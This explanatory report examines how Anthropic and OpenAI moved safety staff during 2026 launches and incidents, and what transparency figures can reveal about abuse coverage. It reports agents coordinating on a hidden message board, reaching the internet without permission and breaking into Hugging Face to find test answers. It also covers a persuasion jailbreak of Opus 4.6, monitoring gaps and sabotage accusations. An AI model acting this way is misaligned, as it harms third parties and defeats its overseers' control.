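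Anthropic relaxed the biology classifiers in August and adjusted its safety interventions again with Fable 5.1 in September (Axios, *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026). Complaints continued in November, when some users accused Claude of sabotaging their machine learning research (Pearl, *One AI Company’s ‘Overcaution’ Seems to Be Many Users’ ‘Sabotage’*, 2026). Edwin Wee Arbus, an Anthropic spokesperson, replied that the company doesn't degrade such answers while the model is in use, but had limited some of Fable 5.2's AI research skills during training. The launch probably kept classifier engineers busy for months, so some of the staff transferred in May might not have returned quickly.

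### TechCrunch's test of Opus 4.6

TechCrunch published its test on 21 August. Its journalists sent Opus 4.6 ten direct requests for explicit sexual content, and the model complied with all ten without special prompting. *Сыграли на чувстве справедливости* (Antipov, 2026) adds that the journalists found similar problems in Haiku 4.5 and the much older Opus 3. An independent researcher in Britain had also given them a method of gradual persuasion, which they reproduced five times. In a separate scenario, Claude refused at first but gave in after the same kind of persuasion. TechCrunch kept full transcripts, and an outside AI safety specialist reviewed its method and judged it sound.

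Ten requests is a small sample, but the result is still informative, because a model that refused 30% of such requests would comply with all ten less than 3% of the time.

Newer models, from Opus 4.7 to Opus 5, resisted the persuasion method, but many customers were still using older ones. Begeek's *Claude : des garde-fous sexuels faciles à contourner* (2026) reports that Opus 4.6 handled about 1.17 million requests on one day in August through OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to many companies' models, and that Haiku 4.5 reached 5 million on its busiest day that month. Microsoft and Amazon also sold both models through their cloud services. In November, Opus 4.6 was still available as a "legacy model", and Dubach (2026) gives 5 February 2027 as the earliest date Anthropic might retire it.

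An Anthropic spokesperson told TechCrunch that romantic and sexual role-play makes up less than 0.1% of conversations with Claude and that safeguards improve with each generation. The spokesperson also said that a way around the rules on adult content doesn't imply a weakness in more dangerous areas. The last point is fair, because Anthropic protects against biological weapons with separate classifiers. The 0.1% figure is less persuasive. It comes from research the company published in 2025, before Opus 4.6 existed, and an average across all users is a poor guide to role-play apps that other companies build on an older model.

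The British researcher worried most about children. Anthropic requires users to be at least 18, but in a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 3% of Americans aged 13 to 17 said they had used Claude. Colorado has since passed a law requiring operators of conversational AI to estimate users' ages and take technically feasible steps to keep explicit material from minors. A company whose safeguards are easy to bypass could find it harder to argue that it had taken those steps.

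### What the two system cards cover

If launches were crowding out older abuse work, Anthropic might have stopped testing some categories. The table compares Anthropic's February *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 with its June card for Fable 5. "Harmless" is the share of harmful requests that got a safe answer.

| Subject of the test | Opus 4.6, February | Fable 5, June |
|---|---|---|
| Single harmful requests | 15 policy areas, 99.64% harmless | 16 policy areas, 96.94% harmless |
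| Harder, disguised versions | 14 policy areas, 99.18% harmless | No separate section |
| Harmless requests on sensitive subjects | 0.68% refused | 0.01% refused |
| Conversations of several turns | Tested | Tested |
| Child safety | Tested | Tested, with "room for improvement" |
| Suicide and self-harm | Tested | Tested, with some regressions |
| Eating disorders | Tested | Tested |
| Political and social bias | Tested | Tested |
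| Election integrity | No separate section | Tested |
| Misuse of Claude's coding tool and computer control | Tested | Tested |
| Influence campaigns run by AI agents | No separate section | Tested |

Anthropic kept every kind of abuse on its list and gave two kinds a section of their own. It had added the harder test as an experiment because models were scoring almost perfectly on the ordinary one. The card for a later model, Claude Sonnet 5, still covers misuse, users' wellbeing and bias, and Anthropic had updated its long-conversation tests to match new threats.

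For Opus 4.6, staff used about 6,000 handwritten prompts in the ordinary tests and 140,000 generated ones in the harder tests, half of them harmful and half benign. They also examined roughly 700 ambiguous exchanges. The June card gives a margin of error for the single-request test but not the number of prompts. If that margin is a 95% interval, it implies about 26,000 graded answers across seven languages.

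Anthropic changed the prompts between testing Opus 4.6 and Fable 5, so the drop from 99.64% to 96.94% doesn't show that Fable 5 is less safe. The new questions about violence, for example, put more weight on planning an attack and less on justifying one. Scores within the June card are easier to compare. Fable 5 gave a harmful answer to 3.06% of the harmful requests and Opus 4.8 to 2.54%, so the new model failed about a fifth more often. This comparison is not exact either, because Anthropic averaged the Opus results over two modes and tested Fable 5 in only one. Mythos Preview had done worse than both, at 4.14%.

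The regressions on self-harm are better evidence that an established category lost some protection on a new model. Anthropic reports that it largely dealt with them, and with the shortfalls in child safety, by changing the instructions Claude receives on Anthropic's own website. It also reports that it is working on a training fix for future models. Companies that build products on Fable 5 write their own instructions, so their users probably don't benefit from the changes on the website. Retraining the model before release might have protected those users too, but it could have delayed the launch. Anthropic could have made that trade-off without moving any staff.

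The February card is harder to reconcile with TechCrunch's result. Opus 4.6 failed 0.36% of Anthropic's harmful requests but all ten of TechCrunch's. So any kind of request that the model always fails could make up at most about 1 in 280 of Anthropic's prompts. Anthropic may have included very few or no plain requests for sexual text. Its graders may also have counted such text as harmless, since the June card defines a harmless answer as one that doesn't facilitate the requested harm, and a story about consenting adults arguably doesn't.

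### Did the transfer weaken protection on Opus 4.6?

Anthropic has admitted moving staff to its cyber safeguards and has given a rough date. The number of people on that work doubled, so about half of those working on it at launch had recently been doing something else. But the company hasn't published a number, named the teams that lost people or said when they returned. They may have come from research or product teams, in which case abuse work lost nobody. No public document shows that anyone left work on sexual content, on older models or on reports from outside researchers.

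Nobody measured Opus 4.6's willingness to write sexual text before August. Released models usually stay the same, so it was probably just as willing in February, about three months before the transfer. Opus 4.7, released on 16 April, resists the persuasion method, which suggests that Anthropic had made progress on the problem in new models before it moved anyone to Fable 5. At most, the transfer delayed a repair to the old model or left a detector around it unattended. There is no sign that Anthropic had planned such a repair.

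Anthropic's highest-priority safeguards also had gaps. From May 2025 to April 2026, its bioweapon classifiers did not run on 133 million contractor chats with Claude, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy covers biological weapons as a catastrophic risk, so low priority is a poor explanation for the gap. The staff transfer for Fable 5 can't explain it either, because the gap ended before the transfer started.

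### Why the older model stayed as it was

Anthropic's view of severity explains more. In July, before TechCrunch's article, the company described banned content as a spectrum from benign to harmful and said that it sometimes responds to the mildest cases only by monitoring them more closely. Leaving adult fiction alone on an old model would fit that approach. The ranking is defensible, since helping criminals break into hospitals is plainly worse than writing erotica for adults. But the published rule simply bans explicit sexual content, so it doesn't show customers how firmly the company enforces the ban. The case for treating the content as mild is also much weaker when the reader is 14.

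Repairing an old model is also difficult. Retraining it would change behaviour that customers have built products around, and Anthropic would have to repeat its tests. Adding a classifier uses computing power and blocks some harmless requests, while withdrawing the model early would break those products. The work also grows with every launch, because Anthropic has to maintain each model it keeps on sale. By November, it had released at least four newer Opus models.

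Still, Anthropic could have repaired the safeguards on Opus 4.6. In June, when the government had forced its best model off the market, the company trained and released a new classifier for Fable 5 in less than three weeks. It had much less at stake with Opus 4.6 and probably judged that the fix wasn't worth the effort, especially since customers could switch to a newer model.

The British researcher had reported the problem through Anthropic's bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding flaws, and by email to its user safety team, but reportedly received only automated replies. *Cross-Model Context Inheritance in Anthropic's Claude* (2026), a researcher's unconfirmed account of reporting a different kind of flaw, describes 94 days without a substantive answer. Its dates put the first report in mid-February, so about 80 of those days had passed before the transfer for Fable 5 began. If the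 account is accurate, the channel was already slow before the transfer.

Reports about the new model got more attention. In June, Anthropic announced a programme for submitting cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 and said it was creating a team to monitor its most important jailbreak channels around the clock. That is a lasting staffing decision, which would stand even if everyone transferred in May had returned to their old job. The slow reporting channel may matter more than the sexual text itself, because Anthropic can't know a report is minor until someone has read it.

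## OpenAI in 2026: safety staff during an incident, a pause and a reorganisation

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI moved staff because its own models had broken into another company's systems, whereas Anthropic had moved staff for a planned launch. That same summer, OpenAI merged its safety and research teams and was preparing a powerful new model called Astra. It confirmed the transfer in one sentence of *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026): "We redirected staff to work on security, safety, and alignment." OpenAI did not say how many people it moved or what they had been doing before.

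### From the "code red" to the pause

Months earlier, OpenAI had begun to concentrate its staff on fewer projects. In December 2025, Sam Altman refocused the company on improving ChatGPT in a "code red" memo. Dataconomy reports that OpenAI wound down several projects unrelated to language models, and that the teams behind its video generator Sora and its image generator DALL-E had limited resources. OpenAI later closed Sora. The closure could have helped with other kinds of abuse, if OpenAI kept the staff who had been looking for Sora deepfakes and gave them other cases.

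| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 2025 | Altman sends the "code red" memo |
| 12 May 2026 | During a training run, an AI agent leaves the first note for other agents on an internal server |
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
| July | OpenAI puts its safety teams under its head of alignment |
| 11–12 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's servers |
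| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its models were involved |
| End of July | OpenAI disbands its Preparedness team, according to a report it disputes |
| 7 August | OpenAI announces that Astra may have critical hacking ability |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces that it paused some training for two weeks |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its incident report and confirms that it redirected staff |
| 3 October | David Robinson's resignation essay appears |

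Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI had been testing how well several models could attack software, and some of the tasks had been too hard for every model it had tried. The agents (models working through long tasks on their own) turned an internal server into a message board, used the server to reach the internet and broke into Hugging Face to look for answers.

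OpenAI attributes the missed warnings to poor communication, not a shortage of staff. One team had seen agents using the message board in late May. When the server failed on 4 July, the leaders handling it did not know about the board or understand its significance. Staff rebuilt the server and restarted the tests, and by 8 July the agents had a new board. The safety teams at X had a similar problem when they couldn't find out which xAI team to warn about Grok.

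### What the pause involved

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level in its Preparedness Framework. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such systems given only a broad goal. Astra had played no part in the break-in.

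Eleven days later, OpenAI described its response in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). For two weeks it had stopped reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for success, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold after that, while smaller training runs and tests continued. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI had never before paused any development over safety concerns.

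OpenAI also widened its monitoring. It admitted that it had concentrated on internal use of its strongest models and on its most advanced training runs, which it considered the highest-risk work. It had not monitored every run in which a model used tools, and the tests behind the break-in were among the runs it missed. OpenAI later checked its current monitoring system against those tests and concluded that the system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

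The new system's detectors check a model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word). They pass suspicious cases to automated investigators, which use more computing power and examine the model's actions and written reasoning. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. If a model has probably broken through a critical security boundary, the system pages safety, security and research staff, who must pause the run unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. A dangerous run could therefore continue for about an hour after the system first detects it.

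OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the inference compute (the computing power used to run a model) for the tasks being monitored. The figure varies a lot between tasks and doesn't apply to the company's total computing power.

The company gave no comparable figure for staff, but an invented example gives a rough idea. Suppose the system sends ten urgent pages a day, and one person from each of the three teams spends the full 30 minutes on each page. That takes 15 hours of staff time a day, or about two full-time jobs. Covering nights and weekends takes far more people. One post staffed around the clock needs at least 4.2 people working 40 hours a week, so three posts need about 13. On-call staff can do other work between pages, but they can't cover a night shift on an abuse queue at the same time.

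This monitoring also has no end date. A company can lend people to a launch for six weeks, but an alert system that runs every night needs permanent staff. If OpenAI did not hire for it, some other team has been getting less done ever since.

The new security rules interrupted some safety work without anyone changing jobs. Many Astra tests and training runs had to wait until staff could move them to better-protected systems. OpenAI said it was moving safety and alignment work first, which implies that some of that work had stopped too.

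### Who moved, and what they left

On 5 August, the OpenAI engineer Michael Dalton told Black Hat, a security conference, that "numerous teams are dropping everything" to get better at detecting and preventing such incidents, according to Cybersecurity Dive (2026). The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly slows research after its own models secretly coordinated hacks* (2026) also reports that many teams put other work on hold. Neither account identifies the teams or the work they put on hold. OpenAI's own statement describes where people were moved to without identifying where they came from.

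Most of them probably came from research. The pause left people who run large training jobs with less to do, and much of the urgent work was on research servers they already knew. OpenAI said the effort had delayed its most advanced research and mentioned no other delays. Forlini reported that OpenAI also told reporters that work on customer-facing products was continuing. That is mildly reassuring, although that work may not include investigating people who misuse the products.

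Abuse teams could still have lost staff to the new monitoring, because it resembles abuse detection. Both use a detector that needs little compute to check everything, a system that needs more compute to examine what the detector flags, and a person to decide the hardest cases. An engineer who builds fraud detectors would be an obvious person to ask for help. OpenAI also concluded that it should have extended more of its customer-facing safeguards to its internal tests. The staff who maintained those safeguards for customers presumably understood them best.

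OpenAI's three August statements contain no figures on fraud, child exploitation or any other abuse by users. The company did introduce its version of ChatGPT for teenagers that month, so at least one child-safety project reached the public during the emergency. But staff had probably finished most of the work on it before July, and its release doesn't show whether they were keeping up with the queue of abuse cases.

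Threat reports and child-safety figures wouldn't settle the question even if they came out on schedule, because they describe investigations and enforcement that staff have already finished. A team could publish its spring cases on time in August while new cases waited. Weekly waiting times for each harm category would be much better evidence, particularly for the weeks before and after 19 July, when OpenAI's investigation began.

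This is weaker evidence of displacement than Anthropic's transfer, because OpenAI did not say how many people moved. Neither company identified a category that lost coverage.

An incident may nevertheless disrupt existing work more than a launch does. Managers usually know a release date weeks ahead, so they can train substitutes, clear a backlog early or hire temporary reviewers. OpenAI's preparedness team was able to rehearse for GPT-4o a month in advance, but nobody could rehearse for an attack that the company discovered on 19 July and disclosed two days later. In that position, managers are likely to take whoever is available and knows the systems, and only later consider who will cover their usual work.

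### The merger and Chen's memo

Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told staff in July that he was leaving. Zeff, who first reported the story for WIRED, had seen a memo to staff from Mark Chen, the chief research officer. Chen wrote that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, the head of alignment, who became vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain, who had led safety teams, became interim head of safety systems.

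Chen, a senior manager, told his staff that the pace of launches was one reason for the merger. He wrote that demands on safety kept increasing because OpenAI was training models much faster and "release cycles have come down greatly". As a result, he wrote, the company had "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before". Outside critics had been making the point about pace for years.

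The memo therefore supports part of the case for displacement. If each launch needs safety work and launches come more often, existing staff will have more to do unless automation or new hires keep up. But Chen was describing a coordination problem, and a new reporting line doesn't add staff. In the passages WIRED published, he did not mention hiring or any task that staff should stop doing.

OpenAI was also losing experienced people. Joshua Achiam, its chief futurist and a long-serving safety researcher, announced his departure in the same week as Heidecke. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) also reports the departures of Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams and left in July, and Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, whose exit became public in August. Axios links the wider executive turnover to preparations for a stock market listing.

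Andrea Vallone, who led safety research related to mental health, left earlier, around October 2025, according to Gizmodo's timeline. Of those who left, she worked most closely on everyday harm, and she left around the time OpenAI was building the protections for users in distress that it had lacked when GPT-4o came out. None of these people moved to a launch, but their departures left fewer senior people to defend existing work when the summer's emergency began.

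### The dispute over the Preparedness team

In mid-August, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. The team had assessed whether new models posed catastrophic risks. According to the newspaper, senior staff in existing teams had taken over separate subjects, such as biology and cybersecurity.

OpenAI answered, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." It said it had strong research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain. Engadget accepted this in *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) and apologised for repeating the report. As Engadget understood it, the only change was that Dylan Scandinaro no longer led the team.

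TNW responded to the denial differently, adding OpenAI's statement to *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) but leaving the original article in place. It noted that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report and that nobody disputed that subjects had been divided among senior staff. No one seems to have lost a job, and Scandinaro stayed at OpenAI to work on the implications of AI systems that improve themselves.

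In both accounts, different people are in charge of different risks, but the accounts differ on whether those people and their staff still form one team. OpenAI's denial is specific about the reporting line, which counts in its favour, but it omits the team's size and whether its members now have other duties. Those details would matter more than the team's name, because a biology specialist who also has research deadlines has less time for risk assessments than one who does nothing else.

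The work does not seem to have collapsed. About a week after the reported closure, OpenAI judged that Astra might have reached the Critical level and restricted work on it, so somebody was still running the tests and drawing inconvenient conclusions from them. The Preparedness team existed to inform this kind of decision. As TNW pointed out, OpenAI has not said who made this one.

The team worked on catastrophic risks, so the dispute has little direct bearing on existing abuse. Disbanding the team would not have taken anyone away from fraud or child safety. It could have freed specialists for other work, though nobody has reported that it did.

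### Safety staff inside the model teams

Chen argued that safety work should be part of developing new models, with "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. Staff who join a project early can change how developers train a model, but those who first see it a week before release can do little more than block it or add a filter. TNW's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* reports critics' objection that a safety team under a head of research is less independent and less able to delay a product. Jan Leike, who led an earlier OpenAI safety team until he quit in 2024, told the Financial Times in August that the company was ignoring safety in favour of "shiny products".

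The Hugging Face incident supports Chen's side of the argument. OpenAI had built strong protections for its customers but had not applied them to its internal tests. It later ran similar tests with ChatGPT's production software and instructions, and found that these could reduce the models' tendency to break into infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. If the people who built the protections had worked alongside the people running the tests, someone might have noticed that the tests lacked them.

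The August pause also weakens the claim that safety staff in a merged organisation can't slow anything down. OpenAI had just combined the teams when it delayed some of its most important training at considerable cost. However, its models had just attacked another company, and its published framework already committed it to act if a model became this dangerous. Neither would apply if a safety employee wanted to postpone an ordinary release over a worrying test result.

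Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an AI safety nonprofit, told Axios that the pause was a legitimate effort to avoid releasing misaligned models, and that without it more researchers would leave (*OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*). He thought how long such efforts last would depend on market pressure and how hard it is to verify alignment. OpenAI was rewriting the framework at the time, so its future commitments could be stronger or weaker than the ones it followed in August.

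Chen's argument is much weaker for abuse that has nothing to do with the next model. Developers can train a chatbot to stop encouraging delusions, so it helps to have a mental health specialist on the model team. Training does much less to stop a romance scammer who asks for 50 affectionate messages, each harmless on its own. A model that refused to write such messages would fail many honest users, so somebody has to recognise the pattern across the messages and close the account.

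Better model training can reduce the amount of abuse, but moving safety staff into a model team does not by itself get more flagged cases reviewed or acted on in time. Detection could get worse if engineers spend less time updating detectors for older models.

Reporting lines also affect which work comes first. An executive responsible for both research and safety has a deadline for the next model, but none for fixing a fraud detector that gets slightly worse each month. If an engineer could either finish a release test or retune the detector, the release test will usually take priority. Many small choices like this took agents away from the FBI's criminal squads after 2001. A separate safety department would also face launch deadlines, but its head would have more reason to object when too many people left the older work.

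It is unclear how much of OpenAI's abuse work this affects. TNW reports that Heidecke's group dealt with alignment, systems for rewarding good behaviour in training, and tests for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's job advertisements put reviewers and the analysts who handle urgent cases in a group called User Safety & Risk Operations, and the published parts of Chen's memo contain nothing about moving that group under Glaese. If it stayed separate, the reviewers kept their managers and queues, and the main risk would be to the detectors and labelling tools that engineers elsewhere in the company build for them.

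### Robinson's objection to trial and error

David Robinson led the writing of safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches during his three and a half years there, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). That averages one every three and a half months. He complained that OpenAI sprints from launch to launch as part of a broader argument he published in The Atlantic on 3 October.

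Robinson wrote that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error", as quoted in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026). The company releases a product, looks for problems and improves the safeguards, which it calls iterative deployment. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), Robinson argued that this method "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures grow as the systems become more capable. He wants AI companies to work more like nuclear power plants and busy airports, where backup systems stop one person's mistake from becoming a disaster. He thinks new laws alone would not be enough.

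Robinson blamed the way the company operates, not his colleagues, whom he called smart, hard-working people who try to make good choices. In an interview for Simon (2026), *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, he repeated that the company's "culture is broken".

The improvements OpenAI listed in reply, such as better live monitoring, are real, and several address Robinson's worry about dangerous models, but they don't address his complaint about pace. The August pause seriously interrupted the launch cycle, but OpenAI introduced it after a failure, which is how Robinson says the company works. The emergency continued into autumn. The News International reports that in the weeks before Robinson resigned, OpenAI had stopped training its most advanced models and notified more than 100 institutions about rogue agents.

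Trial and error is easier to defend when the risk is everyday abuse than when a model can attack hospitals. One more scam email usually does limited damage, and criminals come up with tricks that no tester would think of before a release. But trial and error depends on investigators and reviewers who look for problems after the release. If a company moves those people to the next launch too soon, it will take longer to find the failures it relied on them to catch.

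## What transparency reports, incident records and staffing figures can show

Outsiders can't see how many investigators OpenAI or its rivals move off older kinds of abuse for a launch. They can see some of what the remaining staff and software get done, because the companies publish how many cases they report to the authorities and, less often, how many accounts they ban. These counts are not a reliable sign of displacement, because fewer actions don't always mean worse protection, and a company can act on more cases than before while missing a larger share of them.

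### Reports of child abuse material

US law requires companies to tell NCMEC about apparent child sexual abuse material they find on their services, so several AI companies have figures for this category. The newest OpenAI number in the table comes from the company's *Trust & transparency* page. The xAI numbers come from a letter to the US Senate by Fernández (2026), xAI's head of government affairs for the Americas. The last column lists what these publications leave out.

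| Company | Jan–Jun 2025 | Jan–Jun 2026 | Unit | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 75,027 | 126,597 | Reports | Worldwide bans and appeals |
| Anthropic | 613 | 15,079 | Pieces of content in 2025, reports in 2026 | Bans by type of abuse |
| xAI | More than 135,000 in all of 2025 | More than 127,000 by 22 April | Reports | Half-year totals, bans and appeals |
| Google | No separate AI figure | No separate AI figure | Reports | The share that comes from AI products |

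OpenAI may file several reports about one user or one image, and its staff file another when they learn more about an especially serious case. The total number of reports is therefore not a count of offenders or images, and it depends partly on how much follow-up work the staff do.

OpenAI's total rose by 69% in a year, after growing far faster from only 947 reports in the first half of 2024. The company gave added review capacity as a reason, according to the WIRED article *OpenAI’s child exploitation reports increased sharply this year* (2025). AI companies rarely link capacity to enforcement in public. If adding capacity raises the number of reports, moving that capacity to a launch could presumably lower it. But an 80-fold rise must also be due in large part to growth in users and uploads, and "capacity" can mean software as well as people.

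xAI filed about 370 reports a day in 2025 and more than 1,100 a day in early 2026. The flood of Grok images in January may explain some of this. xAI had also resubmitted reports on 28,255 users by 10 January, because NCMEC had found the originals short of detail. If the 2026 total includes some of those, the real increase is smaller.

Many of xAI's 2025 reports were also of little use to the police, so they raised the report count but did very little for coverage. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* lists xAI among 12 companies most of whose reports lacked the information needed to work out where the offence had happened. xAI has since added names, email addresses and phone numbers where it has them, and NCMEC noted a significant improvement in early 2026. Senator Grassley (2026), whose questions prompted the letter, wrote that NCMEC still saw room for more improvement.

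NCMEC received 1.5 million reports linked to generative AI in 2025, and Amazon sent 1.1 million of them after scanning AI training data. Amazon's reports contained nothing that investigators could act on, and none concerned AI-generated images. Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* explains that companies tick the "Generative AI" box on the reporting form for different reasons. NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) counts just over 7,000 reports about users who had made or possessed AI-generated images. Another 133,000 had too little information for NCMEC to tell how anyone had used AI.

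### Anthropic's bans and appeals

Anthropic also publishes worldwide totals for bans and appeals. In this table, a successful appeal is one in which the company reversed the ban.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Successful appeals | Success rate | Sent to NCMEC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jul–Dec 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% | 421 pieces of content |
| Jan–Jun 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% | 613 pieces of content |
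| Jul–Dec 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% | 5,005 pieces of content |
| Jan–Jun 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% | 15,079 reports |

Bans rose almost eightfold between the last two periods, and much of this probably reflects growth in users. Claude had 56 million monthly app users in May 2026, about 7.4 times as many as a year earlier, according to Sensor Tower estimates in the newsletter The Relentless Optimist. Bans grew about 16.5-fold over roughly the same year, so bans per app user a little more than doubled. This ratio is only a rough guide, because the app figures omit people who use Claude in other ways and one spammer can open thousands of accounts.

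Anthropic also changed how it described bans. With its figures for late 2024, it described them as a response to breaches of its Usage Policy. A year later, it also listed breaches of its terms of service and of its rules on which countries can use Claude. Some of the increase may therefore be unrelated to fraud, child abuse or any other harm.

The rise in successful appeals is more worrying. Users appealed about 3.5% of bans in both of the last two periods, but the share of appeals they won rose from 3% to 11%. The share of successful appeals at YouTube also rose in 2020, when software replaced reviewers. Anthropic may have banned more accounts automatically and made more mistakes, or it may have put more people on appeals and caught more of its mistakes. Moving staff to Fable 5's cyber safeguards in May could have contributed if it left fewer people to check bans, but the total doesn't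 show whether the mistakes came in January or June.

In its child-safety figures for 2026, Anthropic attributes 12,614 reports to hash-matching, 2,018 to a classifier for new images and 193 to other dangers such as grooming and trafficking. (These add up to 254 fewer than the published total.) Hash-matching was the only method Anthropic described in early 2025, and it still produces 84% of the reports. It continues to run while staff work on a launch, so the total could keep rising even if nobody had time for the harder cases.

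Reports of grooming and trafficking probably depend more on human judgement, but there are too few of them to reveal a short gap. Anthropic filed 193 in half a year, or about seven a week. If staff filed a third fewer for six weeks, the total would drop by about 15, but a count of this size normally varies by about 14 from one period to the next by chance.

### How a count can rise while protection gets worse

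Suppose abuse doubles after a launch because the new model attracts more users, and coverage falls because some investigators are busy with the model.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Cases of abuse | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Coverage | 60% | 40% |
| Actions by the company | 600 | 800 |
| Missed cases | 400 | 1,200 |

Suppose abuse doubles while coverage, the share of cases the company acts on, falls from 60% to 40%. The company's next transparency report would show a third more enforcement actions, even though the company had missed three times as many cases. The number of actions is the number of cases multiplied by coverage, so it falls only if coverage shrinks by a larger factor than abuse grows. With abuse doubled, coverage would have to drop below 30% before the published number fell.

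A launch can increase abuse and reduce coverage at the same time, so raw counts are least reliable in the weeks that matter. Checking a random sample of all use would let the company estimate the 1,200 missed cases as well as the 800 it acted on. But sampling takes trained reviewers, and a company short of staff may cut it early, as Facebook did in 2020.

OpenAI's 69% increase in NCMEC reports is consistent with the company getting better at finding abuse, but also with abuse doubling while detection got worse, so a rising count is not necessarily bad news.

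### Why half a year is too long

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic released Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Fable 5, and moved staff to work on Fable 5's cyber safeguards. Fortune (2026) reported that Fable 5 returned after the government's restrictions on 1 July, the first day of the next reporting period. The total for the first half therefore covers all three launches and the staff move, and the work of bringing Fable 5 back is split between that total and the next one.

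A short drop in enforcement is also hard to see in a six-month total. Suppose a company faces 1,000 cases of abuse a week and normally catches 60% of them, but catches only 40% during a six-week launch. Over 26 weeks it catches 14,400 cases instead of 15,600, a fall of about 8%. That would not stand out in Anthropic's series of bans, where the smallest change between consecutive periods was 37%.

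The total may not fall if reviewers catch up before the period ends, as in the earlier example of ten reviewers lent to a launch.

The companies also launch models so often that there are few quiet periods to compare with. The OpenAI launches that David Robinson worked on came at a rate of nearly two every six months.

Reports on individual investigations don't solve the timing problem. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations its investigators disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in seven areas including scams, surveillance and influence campaigns. It shows that investigations in those areas continued during a period that included the transfer. But Anthropic chose the cases and published them together in September. The previous report came out ten months earlier, in November 2025, after two others that year in March and August. The longer gap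 could mean that investigators were busy elsewhere, or that the company decided to publish one large report.

### A test for displacement

A company could test for displacement with data it probably already has. For each harm category, it would need the weekly number of cases that arrived, the hours staff worked on them, and the share they closed before a deadline. The deadline should reflect how quickly that kind of abuse causes harm.

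Analysts would mark the launch dates and compare a category that lent staff with a category that kept them. If $Y$ is the average share of cases closed on time, the estimated effect of lending staff is:

$$D = (Y_{\text{lent, during}} - Y_{\text{lent, before}}) - (Y_{\text{kept, during}} - Y_{\text{kept, before}})$$

Suppose the fraud team lends people to a launch and the share of cases it handles on time falls from 90% to 70%. Over the same period, a team that kept all its staff falls from 95% to 90% because the launch brings more traffic. Economists would subtract the second team's 5-point decline from the fraud team's 20-point decline, a method called difference-in-differences. This removes the part of the decline that the launch would have caused even if nobody had moved, so the estimated effect of moving staff is a drop of 15 percentage points.

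Chance matters here too. If the gap between the two teams normally varies by about six points from week to week, comparing six launch weeks with the 12 before them gives a standard error of about three points:

$$6 \times \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{6} + \tfrac{1}{12}} = 3$$

A 15-point loss would stand out, but a three-point loss would be hard to distinguish from noise without data from several launches. The real uncertainty would be larger than if the weeks were independent, because a backlog carries over from one week to the next.

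The biggest difficulty is choosing the comparison team, because the method assumes that the two categories would have changed by the same amount if nobody had moved. A new image generator could easily break this assumption by increasing child abuse images much more than fraud. Analysts could reduce the problem by counting only cases from older products, or by comparing launches where the fraud team lent staff with launches where it didn't. If arrivals stay high after the launch but the on-time share improves when the staff return, the loan becomes a much more likely cause of the earlier decline.

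An organisation chart doesn't reliably show which teams kept their staff, so the company would need to record hours by type of case, as the FBI did. Managers may also borrow staff from the comparison team to fill the gap in fraud work. Both teams would then get worse, and the test would understate the loss.

### What outsiders can learn about response times

Public figures fall far short of showing what happens to existing abuse work when safety staff are moved to a model launch. The closest are the median response times for EU users, broken down by category, in OpenAI's yearly reports under the EU's Digital Services Act. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains how the company calculated them. The method is poorly suited to finding backlogs.

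For a broad category such as the protection of minors, OpenAI takes the median time for each subcategory and then the median of those medians, regardless of how many cases each subcategory contains. Suppose one subcategory has 10,000 cases and a median of 100 hours, while two others have five cases each and a median of one hour. The published figure for the category would be one hour. Even a properly weighted median can hide long delays, because nearly half the cases could wait for weeks without changing it.

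The counts also need careful interpretation. If OpenAI removes a piece of content and closes the account, it counts two actions. It counts some warnings as suspensions. It also files each complaint under the category the user chose, even if reviewers later decide the problem was something else. OpenAI discloses these practices and warns that the data may not be comparable between years.

Outsiders can also measure response times. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports* describes a small test from September 2025. Researchers posing as a 13-year-old in Ireland reported 20 harmful answers from ChatGPT. After two weeks they had received one reply, which took seven days and didn't identify the answer it was about.

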